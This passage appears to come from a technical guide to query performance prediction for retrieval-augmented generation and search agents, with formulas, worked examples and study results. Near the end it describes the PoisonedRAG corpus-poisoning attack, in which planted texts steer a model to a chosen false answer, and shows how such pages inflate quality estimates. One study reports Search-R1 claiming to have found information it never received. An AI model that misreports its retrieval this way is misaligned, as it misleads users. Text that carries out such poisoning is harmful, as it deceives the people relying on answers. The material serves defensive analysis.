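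Suppose the first five results have an average similarity of 0.80 and scores of about 0.60, while the last five have an average similarity of 0.60 and scores of about 0.45. The ratio is (0.80 × 0.60²) / (0.60 × 0.45²) = 2.4. In a flat list, where the similarity is 0.60 at both ends and the scores only fall from 0.56 to 0.54, the ratio is 1.08. Like NQC, the predictor therefore gives a flat list a lower quality estimate.

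Dense-QPP, which Faggioli and colleagues proposed in 2023 for conversational search, measures how tightly the query and the top documents cluster. Treat each embedding as a point in space and draw the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains the query and the top k documents. Its volume is

volume = (max₁ − min₁) × (max₂ − min₂) × … × (max_d − min_d)

where max₁ and min₁ are the largest and smallest values in the first of the d dimensions. A small box suggests good retrieval, so the predictor has to reverse the scale, for instance by taking the negative logarithm.

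In two dimensions, suppose the query is at (0.50, 0.50) and three documents are at (0.60, 0.40), (0.55, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.45). The box measures 0.10 by 0.10, so its volume is 0.01. Moving the first document to (0.90, 0.40) increases the volume to 0.04. Real embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, and the product of so many small numbers can be too small for a computer to store. Adding the logarithms of the side lengths avoids this.

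Another method is also called Dense-QPP. According to *Query Performance Prediction using Relevance Judgments Generated by Large Language Models* (Meng, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024), it adds random noise to the query's embedding, searches again and checks how much the ranking changes. A developer who compares published results needs to know which method each paper tested.

### How researchers judge a predictor

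To test a predictor, researchers take a set of queries with human relevance grades and calculate the true quality of each result list, for example its nDCG. They then check whether the predictor puts the queries in the same order. Spearman's rho (ρ) is one measure of the agreement. When there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of queries and d is the difference between a query's predicted rank and its true rank. Suppose the predicted ranks of five queries are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the true ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

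Many QPP papers instead report Kendall's tau (τ), which is the number of query pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. In the example, eight of the ten pairs are in the right order, so τ is 0.6, whereas ρ was 0.8. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Some papers also use Pearson's r, which measures how close the values themselves come to a straight-line relationship.

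These correlations depend heavily on the test conditions. In Ganguly and colleagues' BM25 experiments, average IDF had a Pearson correlation of only 0.25 with the share of relevant documents in the top ten, but 0.50 with average precision (AP), which also rewards finding all the relevant documents. They also report that NQC predicts AP better than WIG does, while WIG predicts nDCG better.

Studies can get different results even with identical queries. Vlachou and Macdonald tested NQC on the 54 queries of a 2020 test set, using an embedding search model called ANCE, and found a τ of 0.08 for nDCG over the top ten results. Meng and colleagues used the same queries and model and found 0.29. Differences in the number of scores used or in other settings may explain the gap, but a developer who read only one of the papers would have a view of NQC that depended heavily on which one they read.

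A correlation also gives no indication of which queries the predictor got wrong. For that, Faggioli and colleagues proposed the scaled absolute rank error (sARE):

sARE = |predicted rank − true rank| / number of queries

The average of this error over all queries is called sMARE. In the five-query example, four queries have an error of 0.2 and one has no error, so sMARE is 0.16. Random ordering of a large set gives about 0.33. Using statistical models, Vlachou and Macdonald estimated the average error for nDCG at 0.26 with BM25 and 0.25 with ANCE, across the predictors they included. This is better than chance, but the predictors still misplace a typical query by about a quarter of the list. With embedding search, the error also depended on the type of question for some quality measures.

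### Predictors that learn from human judgements

The predictors so far need no training, but BERT-QPP (Arabzadeh, Khodabakhsh and Bagheri, 2021) does. It trains BERT, an early and fairly small language model, on queries for which the true value of a quality measure is known. In the version that most papers test, the model takes the query together with the top-ranked document and estimates that measure. Predicting a different measure requires training another copy.

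Vlachou and Macdonald doubted that this was worth the effort. They compared BERT-QPP with MonoT5, a reranker trained only to estimate relevance, using MonoT5's score for the top document as the prediction. The target was the reciprocal rank, 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document. For BM25 results on the 2020 queries, MonoT5's score had a τ of 0.53, against 0.40 for the better version of BERT-QPP. They concluded that BERT-QPP was only estimating the relevance of one document, and that the computing time would be better used for reranking.

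QPP-GenRE, a method from Meng and colleagues, uses a language model to label many passages, one at a time, as "Relevant" or "Irrelevant" to the query. It then treats these labels as if they were human grades and calculates whichever measure the developer wants.

Suppose the model marks the passages at ranks 1, 3 and 4 as relevant and the other seven in the top ten as irrelevant. The reciprocal rank is 1. For nDCG, with a grade of 1 for each relevant passage, the discounted grades sum to 1 + 0.50 + 0.43 = 1.93. If these are the only relevant passages in the collection, the best possible order would give 2.13, so nDCG is 0.91. But if there are seven more further down the list, all ten passages in an ideal top ten would be relevant, giving 4.54, so nDCG is only 0.43. Meng and colleagues, who use a slightly different discount, therefore have the model judge the first 200 results, even though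 nDCG covers only the first ten.

The experiment used LLaMA-7B, a small open model, trained further on human judgements for about 7,000 queries. The training took an hour and a half on one graphics processor. The table gives the Pearson correlation between predicted and true nDCG for BM25 results on four years of test queries.

| Predictor | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQC | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
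| WIG | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| BERT-QPP | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Language model asked for one overall score | −0.02 | 0.17 | 0.24 | −0.07 |
| QPP-GenRE, 10 passages judged | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| QPP-GenRE, 200 passages judged | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

QPP-GenRE's lead is large in 2019 and 2021 but small in 2020 and 2022. When it judges only ten passages, it falls behind WIG in two of the four years. The same model does badly when asked to give the whole list a single score from 0 to 1, and further training on that task helped only in some years. A stronger model might do better, but in this experiment it worked better to split the task into small judgements and do the arithmetic with ordinary software.

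The individual judgements were inaccurate. On the 2019 queries, the model identified 752 (30%) of the 2,501 passages that human assessors had marked as relevant, and it wrongly marked 553 others as relevant. The predictions could still correlate well with true quality because misses that are spread fairly evenly across queries lower all the estimates without changing their order much. A developer can inspect these errors passage by passage, which is impossible with a single number such as NQC.

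### Predictions from similar queries

One short query gives a predictor little to work with, and an awkward choice of words can distort its scores. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *RAQG-QPP*, supplement it with query variants, which are other queries that ask for much the same thing. Their method has five steps:

1. Search a collection of more than 800,000 past queries from Bing for ones similar to the new query.
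2. Take a document known to be relevant to each of these and use its text to search the same collection again. For "how are some sharks warm blooded", the first step found a query about snakes, and the second found one about whale sharks.
3. Rank all these candidates by how far their search results overlap with those of the new query.
4. If more variants are needed, show the best candidate to a language model and have it write new ones.
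5. Apply a simple predictor, such as NQC, to the results for the original query and for each variant, and combine the values.

The combined prediction is

(1 − λ) × prediction for the query + λ × weighted average of the predictions for the variants

where the weights are the overlaps from step 3 and λ sets how much the variants count. Suppose NQC is 0.02 for the original query. One variant has an NQC of 0.08 and an overlap of 0.6, and another has an NQC of 0.04 and an overlap of 0.2. The variants' weighted average is (0.6 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.04) / 0.8 = 0.07. With λ at 0.5, the combined prediction is 0.045.

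The gain was large for BM25 results reranked by MonoT5. NQC alone had a τ of 0.17 with AP and 0.03 with nDCG. With five variants written by a small Llama model from one retrieved example, the correlations rose to 0.44 and 0.27. When embedding search supplied the documents for MonoT5, the same method raised τ from 0.12 to 0.24 for AP and from 0.01 to 0.07 for nDCG, so it still barely predicted nDCG.

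Much of the gain depends on running the variants through BM25 instead of the reranked system. In a test with one retrieved variant, τ for AP was 0.40 with BM25 and 0.25 with the reranked system. This suggests that the method partly predicts how hard the topic is in general, rather than how well the reranker handled the particular query. The best λ was about 0.3 for the 2019 queries and above 0.5 for the 2020 queries, so a developer would need to tune it on queries like the agent's own.

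### Choosing a predictor for a search engine

A predictor that works with one search engine may fail with another. The table gives Vlachou and Macdonald's τ values for nDCG over the top ten results, for the 43 queries from 2019 and then the 54 from 2020. ANCE and TCT-ColBERT are embedding search models.

| Predictor | BM25 | ANCE | TCT-ColBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum score | 0.16 / 0.21 | 0.32 / 0.29 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
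| NQC | 0.28 / 0.44 | 0.46 / 0.08 | 0.24 / 0.25 |
| A-pairRatio | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.40 / 0.27 | 0.26 / 0.36 |
| BERT-QPP | 0.25 / 0.35 | 0.12 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.17 |

For BM25, NQC is a sensible first choice because it needs only the scores. A-pairRatio did about as well, but it needs embeddings, and Tian and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer who has embeddings for the whole collection may as well search with them. For embedding search, A-pairRatio and the maximum were steadier than NQC. Clarity is a poor choice there because its correlation with nDCG was slightly negative in Meng and colleagues' tests with ANCE.

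NQC is unreliable with rerankers such as MonoT5 because their scores have fixed limits. Suppose a reranker scores every relevant passage near 1 and every other passage near 0. If a share p of the list is relevant, the standard deviation is about √(p × (1 − p)). This is 0.5 when half the passages are relevant and 0 when none or all of them are, so NQC would be the same for a useless list and a perfect one. Real scores are less extreme, but they still break NQC's assumption that a wider spread means better results. The maximum score avoids this problem because it directly estimates the best document's relevance.

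NQC still does well on average. *Breaking Flat* (Santra, Basuchowdhuri and Ganguly, 2026) compared 13 predictors on eight ranking systems, including BM25, embedding search and MonoT5. NQC's average τ was 0.38 for AP and 0.27 for nDCG, both at or near the top. BERT-QPP averaged 0.21 and 0.15. A predictor related to the volume method measures how widely the top five embeddings spread, and it averaged 0.17 and 0.06. A τ of 0.27 means that even NQC put only about 64% of query pairs in the right order for nDCG.

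No one has found a predictor that works everywhere. *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction* (2025) tested predictors on four document collections and found weak correlations overall. Predictors designed for word matching did even worse on neural search. Embedding-based predictors didn't solve the problem on neural search, and they didn't transfer to word matching.

The choice also depends on how long the agent can wait. The maximum, NQC and WIG take almost no time, because they are simple arithmetic on scores the search engine has already produced. A-pairRatio with five documents at each end needs only 20 comparisons of embeddings. Meng and colleagues timed the learned methods on a single A100 graphics processor:

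| Method | Time per query |
|---|---|
| BERT-QPP, one measure | 0.03 seconds |
| QPP-GenRE, 10 passages | 0.45 seconds |
| QPP-GenRE, 100 passages | 1.57 seconds |
| QPP-GenRE, 200 passages | 2.85 seconds |

QPP-GenRE would add 4.5 to 28 seconds for an agent that makes ten searches. RAQG-QPP needs an extra BM25 search for each query variant, and a call to a language model if it writes new variants. A developer could run a predictor that needs little compute on every search and use QPP-GenRE only when a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

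### From ordering queries to making decisions

Ranking queries by difficulty is of limited use to an agent, which handles one query at a time. It might instead need to know which of several search engines did best on that query. *Breaking Flat* also tests this, by having each predictor rank the eight systems for each query. The predictors did much worse at this task. NQC's τ for AP fell from 0.38 to 0.09, and the best predictor, BERT-QPP, reached only 0.12, which means it put about 56% of pairs of systems in the right order. Different systems often return many of the same documents for a query, so a predictor has fewer differences to use.

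A second paper by the same three researchers, *Beyond Correlations* (2026), judges predictors by whether they improve a practical task. Eight systems answer the same query, and the software merges their lists by adding up each document's scores. The predictor supplies a weight for each list, so that documents from lists it rates highly gain more:

merged score = Σ (predicted quality of the list × document's score in that list)

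If the predictions are good, weighting each list by its predicted quality should produce a better merged ranking than weighting all the lists equally. On the 2019 queries, equal weights gave an AP of 0.500. Weights from NQC raised it to 0.517, and weights from RSD, which averages the spread over random samples of the top documents, raised it to 0.523. Weights from WIG and BERT-QPP lowered it slightly, to 0.493 and 0.498.

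NQC had a slightly higher correlation with AP than RSD on those queries, but RSD was more useful for merging. Across all 13 predictors, correlation with AP and usefulness for merging agreed only moderately, with a τ of 0.48 for 2019 and 0.68 for 2020. A developer should therefore test a predictor on the decision it will inform, such as whether to search again. The merging results are encouraging, but they don't show that a predictor is good enough for that kind of decision, because merging can succeed with weights that are only roughly right.

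A predictor that ranks queries well still doesn't provide a probability. Rank correlation ignores the size of the numbers, so it would stay the same if a developer doubled every NQC value. Even from a predictor with a ρ of 1, the developer would learn only that the warranty search ranks, for example, 40th out of 100. That rank might mean excellent results in a set of easy queries or useless ones in a hard set.

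QPP-GenRE's output is easier to interpret because it estimates a familiar measure, but Meng and colleagues found that its estimates of reciprocal rank were mostly too low. nDCG measures the quality of the ranking, so even a perfectly accurate estimate of 0.7 would not mean a 70% chance that the documents support a correct answer. To attach a probability to the warranty search's NQC of 0.072, the developer would need a record of how often earlier searches with similar values led to correct answers.

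## Checking whether the estimate predicts a correct answer

A predictor can be good at recognising relevant results and still not help an agent, because a relevant document doesn't always improve the answer. A developer therefore needs to compare the predictor's values with the quality of the agent's answers as well as with relevance grades.

### Predictors and answers in two search agents

Tian and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 by running two agents, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, on the 3,610 test questions of Natural Questions. Both agents are versions of Qwen2.5-7B that learned to search by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Only Search-R1 had trained on other questions from Natural Questions. The agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia using BM25, BM25 reranked by MonoT5, or an embedding model called E5, and received the top three documents for each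 search.

Better search engines led to better answers and fewer searches. Search-R1's F1 rose from 0.42 with BM25 to 0.57 with E5, while its average number of searches fell from 2.5 to 2.0.

Tian and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between the predictor's value for the agent's first query and the F1 of the final answer. Dense-QPP here is the method that measures the volume of a box around the embeddings.

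| Predictor | Search-R1: BM25 / MonoT5 / E5 | R1-Searcher: BM25 / MonoT5 / E5 |
|---|---|---|
| NQC | 0.13 / 0.05 / 0.24 | 0.12 / 0.01 / 0.05 |
| Maximum score | – / 0.24 / 0.24 | – / 0.17 / 0.09 |
| Dense-QPP | – / – / 0.19 | – / – / 0.08 |
| A-pairRatio | – / – / 0.25 | – / – / 0.03 |

All the correlations are positive but weak. In ordinary retrieval, where the target is ranking quality, the best predictors have correlations above 0.5. The study reports every correlation as statistically significant, which can't be right for the two lowest, because with 3,610 questions a correlation must be above about 0.033 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level.

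A-pairRatio was the best predictor for Search-R1 with E5 and the worst for R1-Searcher with the same search engine. Tian and colleagues suggest that Search-R1 makes better use of its documents, so poor retrieval harms its answers more. They used only the first query's value, and combining the values from all of an agent's searches might work better.

A much simpler signal, the number of searches the agent made, did better for Search-R1. Its correlation with F1 was between −0.28 and −0.32, depending on the search engine, so runs with more searches tended to end in worse answers. The total is known only when the agent finishes, but an agent on its fourth search already has some reason for doubt.

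### Estimates fall over successive searches

The average estimate also fell from the first search to the fifth, for both agents and nearly every predictor. The exception was NQC with MonoT5, an unreliable pairing. The average for the fifth search includes only questions that the agent hadn't settled by then, and these are probably harder, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the agents wrote worse queries over time. Tian and colleagues consider the harder questions the most likely explanation, although they also suspect that poor results from early searches confuse the agent's later reasoning.

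The published version of the study describes one run in which Search-R1 gave a wrong answer. The question was "chris cornell she's going to change the world", and the right answer was the song "Can't Change Me", which contains that lyric. Search-R1 mistook the lyric for a title, left the singer's name out of its second query and finally answered "Eric Clapton". The maximum scores for its three searches were 0.84, 0.79 and 0.85. In a successful run about Villanova's basketball titles, both searches scored 0.93.

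So the estimates were lower in the failed run, but they didn't show where it went wrong. The third search scored highest of the three, although Tian and colleagues judged its documents only weakly related to the query. A predictor also compares the results with the query the agent wrote, so it can give a high estimate even when that query no longer matches what the user asked.

Tian and colleagues proposed two uses for the estimates but tested neither. The software could keep the agent from seeing results with low estimates, or developers could train the agent to write better queries by using the estimate as a reward. Two later training methods, *SmartSearch* (2026) and *AutoSearch* (2026), reward agents for individual search steps as well as for correct answers, but such a reward need not come from a QPP score.

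### What a correlation of 0.25 is worth

Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions and gets half of them right. Suppose also that the chance of a right answer rises steadily with the estimate, and that the correlation is 0.25. Sorting the questions by their estimates then gives five groups of 200:

| Estimate | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 33% | 41% | 50% | 59% | 67% |

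This is enough to help an agent decide where to spend extra effort. If it can search again for only 200 questions, choosing the fifth with the lowest estimates will include about 135 wrong answers, compared with 100 if it chooses at random. With a correlation of 0.05, the lowest and highest fifths would be 47% and 53% right, and sorting by the estimate would hardly help.

Even at 0.25, the estimate is a poor way to judge any single answer. A third of the answers in the lowest group are right, and a third in the highest group are wrong. An agent that discarded its documents whenever the estimate fell in the lowest fifth would put about 65 right answers at risk.

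The correlation also doesn't show that good documents caused the good answers. A famous subject tends to have many good pages, and the model has probably learned about it in training too. The estimate and the answer quality would then rise together even if the documents contributed nothing.

### Predicting utility and predicting answer quality

The January 2026 study by Tian and colleagues addresses this problem by predicting answer quality and utility separately. Answer quality is the F1 of the answer written with the documents, and utility, as before, is the improvement over answering without them. The study used plain RAG, with a small Llama model answering the same 3,610 questions from the top two documents.

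The predictions draw on three families of features. The first consists of QPP predictors, including NQC, the maximum score and BERT-QPP.

The second is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model that reads it:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

A token is a word or part of a word. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. Tian and colleagues calculated the perplexity of the documents, given the question, and of the finished answer. A low perplexity for the answer means the model was confident in the answer's wording.

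The third family rates the documents without using the question. It includes readability formulas, which use features such as sentence length and word difficulty, and QualT5, a model trained to estimate how useful a passage is for searches in general.

Linear regression on 8,757 other questions gave each feature a weight, and the prediction was the weighted sum of the features. The table gives Spearman correlations for BM25, MonoT5 and E5, in that order.

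| Features | Utility | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best single QPP predictor | 0.19 / 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.22 / 0.30 / 0.25 |
| All QPP predictors | 0.21 / 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.29 / 0.30 |
| All features available before the answer | 0.24 / 0.24 / 0.21 | 0.29 / 0.33 / 0.31 |
| Answer perplexity alone | 0.15 / 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.30 / 0.26 / 0.29 |
| QPP predictors and answer perplexity | 0.24 / 0.23 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.36 / 0.39 |
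| All features | 0.25 / 0.26 / 0.25 | 0.37 / 0.39 / 0.40 |

Most of the improvement in predicting answer quality comes from combining QPP with the answer's perplexity. QPP describes the search results and perplexity describes the model's confidence, so each adds information the other lacks. Readability and document quality add little.

Utility was harder to predict, with a correlation of only about 0.25 even when every feature was used. This matters for an agent deciding how far to trust its documents, because a high predicted answer quality may only mean that the model could have answered correctly without them.

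With E5, as the number of documents given to the model rose from two to ten, predictions made before the model answered became less accurate, while answer perplexity became a better predictor. With ten documents, adding QPP and the other early features did little to improve on answer perplexity alone.

### Including the answer in the prediction

Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, obtained much higher correlations by training predictors directly on the benefit of retrieval. They define the gain as a ratio instead of a difference:

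gain = log(quality with documents / quality without them)

A tiny constant in both quantities prevents division by zero. Doubling the quality gives a gain of 0.69, whether from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.4 to 0.8. A negative gain means the documents made the answer worse, which happened for more than 30% of HotpotQA questions in one set-up.

Dado and colleagues compared predictors that work before retrieval, after retrieval and after the model has written an answer. They used two language models, two search engines and three question sets, each with 3,600 test questions. A separate model judged each answer's quality by whether it followed from the reference answer. The table gives Pearson correlations with the actual gain for Falcon3-10B and E5.

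| What the predictor uses | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (average IDF) | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Search scores (NQC) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Question and passages, trained | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| The same, plus the answer with retrieval | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| The same, plus the answer without retrieval | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| The same, plus both answers | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

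The predictors in the last four rows start from ModernBERT, a small language model, and learn from 24,000 questions with known answers. The version with both answers did best in every set-up.

This is because the gain depends on what the model knows as well as on what the passages contain. The model's unaided answer provides information about its knowledge that search scores don't. If the unaided answer is that a warranty lasts one year and the passages clearly support two, retrieval will probably help. Giving the predictor both answers, with and without retrieval, also helps because the gain must be zero when they are identical.

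The model has to answer twice before the predictor can run. Dado and colleagues therefore built another version, Internal Prober, which uses the model's internal state after it has processed the question and passages but before it writes anything. This cut the computation for generating text by 82% to 95% and still reached correlations of 0.54, 0.46 and 0.54 on the three question sets. Internal Prober needs access to the model's internals, so it can't work with a commercial model that developers can reach only through an interface.

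They also tested these predictions in practice by using the documents only when the predicted gain was positive. With Falcon3, BM25 and GPT-4o as the judge, the average score on Natural Questions was 0.38 without retrieval and 0.48 with retrieval for every question. Internal Prober's choices raised it to 0.50, while perfect choices would have given 0.56. On HotpotQA the improvement was less than 0.01. Gains were generally smaller with E5, whose results contained less distracting material to filter out.

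Most developers would need a lot of data to reproduce the trained predictors. Dado and colleagues trained a separate ModernBERT predictor for each combination of language model, search engine, question set and quality measure, 36 for each type. The correlations are therefore for questions like those each predictor was trained on, and a shop with only a few hundred graded warranty questions should expect weaker ones.

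### When the best search gives a worse answer

An agent also has to choose between different wordings of the same question. Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues (2026), in *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?*, tested whether a predictor could make this choice. They took 56 queries from a public RAG benchmark and had GPT-4o write 30 variants of each, using six rewriting methods. Some methods added explanations or a draft answer to the query. A model then wrote an answer for each variant using the top five documents retrieved.

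Human assessors had listed the facts that a good answer to each query should contain. The strict score in the table is based on how many of the essential facts an answer fully supports. The MuGI row gives the average result of using MuGI, one of the rewriting methods, for every query.

| How the variant was chosen | BM25: nDCG / strict score | Embedding search: nDCG / strict score |
|---|---|---|
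| Original query | 0.285 / 0.227 | 0.557 / 0.328 |
| MuGI every time | 0.387 / 0.349 | 0.535 / 0.364 |
| Highest maximum IDF | 0.360 / 0.377 | 0.532 / 0.386 |
| Highest NQC | 0.331 / 0.355 | 0.580 / 0.321 |
| Best true nDCG | 0.644 / 0.344 | 0.723 / 0.354 |
| Best true strict score | 0.374 / 0.536 | 0.571 / 0.569 |

The last two rows show what perfect choices would achieve. With BM25, picking the variant with the best ranking gives a strict score of 0.344. The best possible score from the same 30 variants is 0.536, and even picking the variant with the rarest word gives 0.377. A perfect predictor of nDCG would therefore still be poor at choosing variants that lead to a correct answer.

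One likely cause is that nDCG gives credit for every relevant document, even if they all contain the same fact. A search that returned five pages giving the length of the warranty would score very well. A search that returned one such page, along with others on excluded parts and registration, might score lower but would support a fuller answer.

NQC shows the same mismatch. With embedding search, NQC had a correlation of 0.33 with nDCG across the variants, but about zero with the strict score. Choosing variants by NQC improved the ranking and slightly worsened the answers.

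Arabzadeh and colleagues recommend predictors that need only the query, because they take little computation and often led to the best answers. The results support this only in part. With BM25, using MuGI for every query raised the strict score from 0.227 to 0.349. Choosing among the variants added another 0.028, for a score of 0.377, so most of the improvement came from rewriting the query. The highest-scoring predictor was one of more than 20, and with 56 queries its small lead could be luck.

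### Agents that run with an estimate

Two studies from autumn 2026 go beyond correlations and let an estimate affect an agent's run. In *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) again tested Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, using questions that require several facts. They made the agents give an interim answer after every search and found that most searches didn't change its quality. In a typical run, only one search, often an early one, made a substantial difference.

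They then trained predictors to estimate the quality of the interim answer and the improvement from the latest search. The inputs included NQC and other QPP values, the text of the run, and the model's confidence. The best predictions of quality had a Pearson correlation above 0.43 with the true values, while improvement was harder to predict. A rule based on both predictions stopped the agents early, which saved about 11% of searches and kept about 98% of the final answer quality.

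Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, used a QPP score to make the search tool refuse to return results when a search had probably failed. They ran 557 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA twice, once with a complete Wikipedia index and once after deleting the articles that contained the answer. A predictor combined 14 statistics of the BM25 scores, some similar to NQC and WIG, into an estimate of whether the search had succeeded. If the estimate was too low, the tool withheld the passages and reported that it had found no reliable results. Chandradevan and colleagues point out that in earlier QPP work on RAG, the agent never received such a signal.

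The table shows how often agents declined to answer when the answer was missing from the index, first for Natural Questions and then for HotpotQA. In the last column, the tool refused every search for these questions, as a perfect predictor would.

| Agent | Normal tool | Refusals based on QPP | Perfect refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15% / 12% | 26% / 26% | 91% / 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21% / 41% | 31% / 56% | 100% / 100% |
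| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% / 41% | 19% / 42% | 34% / 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1% / 2% | 2% / 3% | 2% / 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% / 2% | 0% / 3% | 3% / 5% |
| Search-R1 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 1% |

The predictor was the weak point for the Qwen3 models. With Qwen3-8B, it refused at least one search for only 16% of the unanswerable Natural Questions items and 37% of the unanswerable HotpotQA items. A better predictor would barely have helped Search-R1 and the two larger Claude models, because they answered even after a refused search. Search-R1 often claimed to have found information it had never received. Sonnet and Opus answered from memory, and were right in 39% of cases where the tool refused every search.

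A gentler signal, in which the tool returned the passages with a warning that they might be irrelevant, had little effect. Qwen3-8B declined to answer only four or five percentage points more often, even though the warning was always correct.

In both studies, software outside the model acted on the QPP estimate, and the model never received it. Whether an agent could weigh such an estimate sensibly in its own reasoning remains untested.

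### A test on logged queries

A developer can find out whether a predictor works for a particular agent by using the agent's own records.

1. Log every search: the user's question, the query the agent wrote, the results and their scores, and the final answer. Keep as many scores as the predictor needs, even if the agent receives only three documents.

2. Take about 500 questions and have someone establish the right answers. Run each question again without search, so that utility can be measured as well as answer quality.

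3. Use half the questions to choose a predictor and its settings, and the other half to test it. Keep all the searches for one question in the same half, since they tend to be similar.

4. Sort the test questions by estimate into five groups and work out the share of right answers in each. Then do the same for only those questions that the model got wrong without search. With 250 test questions, a correlation below about 0.12 could easily be chance. Check too whether the predictor does better than counting the agent's searches.

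5. Try out the decision the estimate is meant to inform. If the agent is supposed to reword its query after a low estimate, do this for the 50 questions with the lowest estimates and for 50 chosen at random. Suppose rewording corrects 12 answers in the first group and nine in the second. Most of the benefit then comes from rewording, and the predictor has added very little. Count the answers that got worse, and the extra time and searches too. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, recommends judging agents on such costs as well as on their answers.

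6. Repeat the test after changing the agent or the search engine. Chandradevan and colleagues set their refusal threshold using Qwen3-8B's queries, aiming to affect at most 5% of answerable questions. On Natural Questions, the tool wrongly refused a search for 5.4% of Qwen3-8B's answerable questions but 13.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Haiku made about four searches per question where Qwen3-8B made one, which gave the predictor more chances to be wrong.

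## What the estimate shows when documents have been planted

Most predictors give a higher estimate when the results closely match the query. This is reasonable if nobody wrote the pages to match it, but an attacker does, so the estimate can rise while the results get worse.

### Why rankings invite manipulation

Website owners try to rank highly because the top results get most of the attention, and some resort to spam. ClueWeb09, a collection of a billion web pages gathered in early 2009, contained a substantial amount of spam. Filtering out this spam with a simple classifier improved the results of nearly all the search systems that researchers tested.

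*Predicting Query Performance on the Web* reports that the clarity predictor, which compares the words in the results with those in the whole collection, works less well on web pages than on uniform test collections. In *Using Document-Quality Measures to Predict Web-Search Effectiveness*, Raiber and Kurland (2013) based predictions on the quality of the documents.

Most manipulation is milder than spam. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information retrieval meets game theory*, studied ranking as a competition between authors who revise their pages after seeing how the search engine ranked them. Authors tended to copy from pages that had previously ranked highly. Nachimovsky and Raiber (2024), in *Competitive Retrieval*, saw the same copying when students competed to rank highly for several queries at once.

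They also proved that the revisions may never end. Suppose two authors compete for three queries, and a page ranks best for a query when 60% of its text is about that query. No page can reach 60% for more than one query. So whatever one author writes, the other can revise a page to win at least two of the three, which gives the first author a reason to revise again.

Search engines usually rank pages by how likely they are to be relevant. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* proves that this can be suboptimal once authors respond to the rankings. Similarly, if agents trusted results with a high NQC, which is a QPP estimate, authors would have a reason to raise it.

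*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates an attack on RAG systems. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook" for the question of who runs OpenAI, and then adds a few texts to the collection. Each text must rank among the search engine's top k results for the question (the retrieval condition), and a model given only that text as context must produce the false answer (the generation condition).

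When an attacker planted five texts for each chosen question from Natural Questions in a collection of 2.7 million passages, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions, even though the attacker had no access to the model or the search engine. The success rate fell to 72% against an agent that wrote its own queries, perhaps partly because an attacker can't know exactly what an agent will search for.

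### How five planted pages change the estimate

No published study appears to have compared QPP values before and after an attack, so the effect has to be worked out from the formulas. The scores in this example are invented.

In the earlier warranty search, the ten clean passages score between 0.53 and 0.62. Suppose someone plants five pages claiming that the warranty lasts five years, and they score 0.90, 0.89, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.88. The planted pages take the top five places, and the five best clean passages, at 0.62, 0.60, 0.58, 0.57 and 0.56, fill the rest of the top ten.

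Planted pages should generally score higher than clean ones, because attackers write them to resemble the question. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to trace the planted texts behind a wrong answer. But the size of the gap in the example is arbitrary.

The planted scores average 0.888 and the clean ones 0.586, so each group's average is 0.151 from the overall mean of 0.737. The attack raises the standard deviation from 0.029 to 0.152, and the gap between the two groups accounts for nearly all of the new value. The collection's score stays at about 0.40, since five pages barely change the average of a large collection.

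| Predictor | Clean results | Five planted pages on top |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum score | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| WIG, top five scores | 0.107 | 0.282 |
| NQC, top ten scores | 0.072 | 0.380 |
| NQC, top five scores | 0.054 | 0.019 |

Three of the four estimates rise sharply, even though the top five results are now all false. NQC over the top five scores falls because the planted pages have nearly equal scores. Whether NQC rises or falls therefore depends on how many scores the developer includes and how many pages the attacker plants. The next table shows the standard deviation on which NQC is based. For ten planted pages, each of the five planted scores is assumed to occur twice.

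| Planted pages | Top five scores | Top ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0.124 | 0.104 |
| 3 | 0.139 | 0.148 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.152 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.007 |

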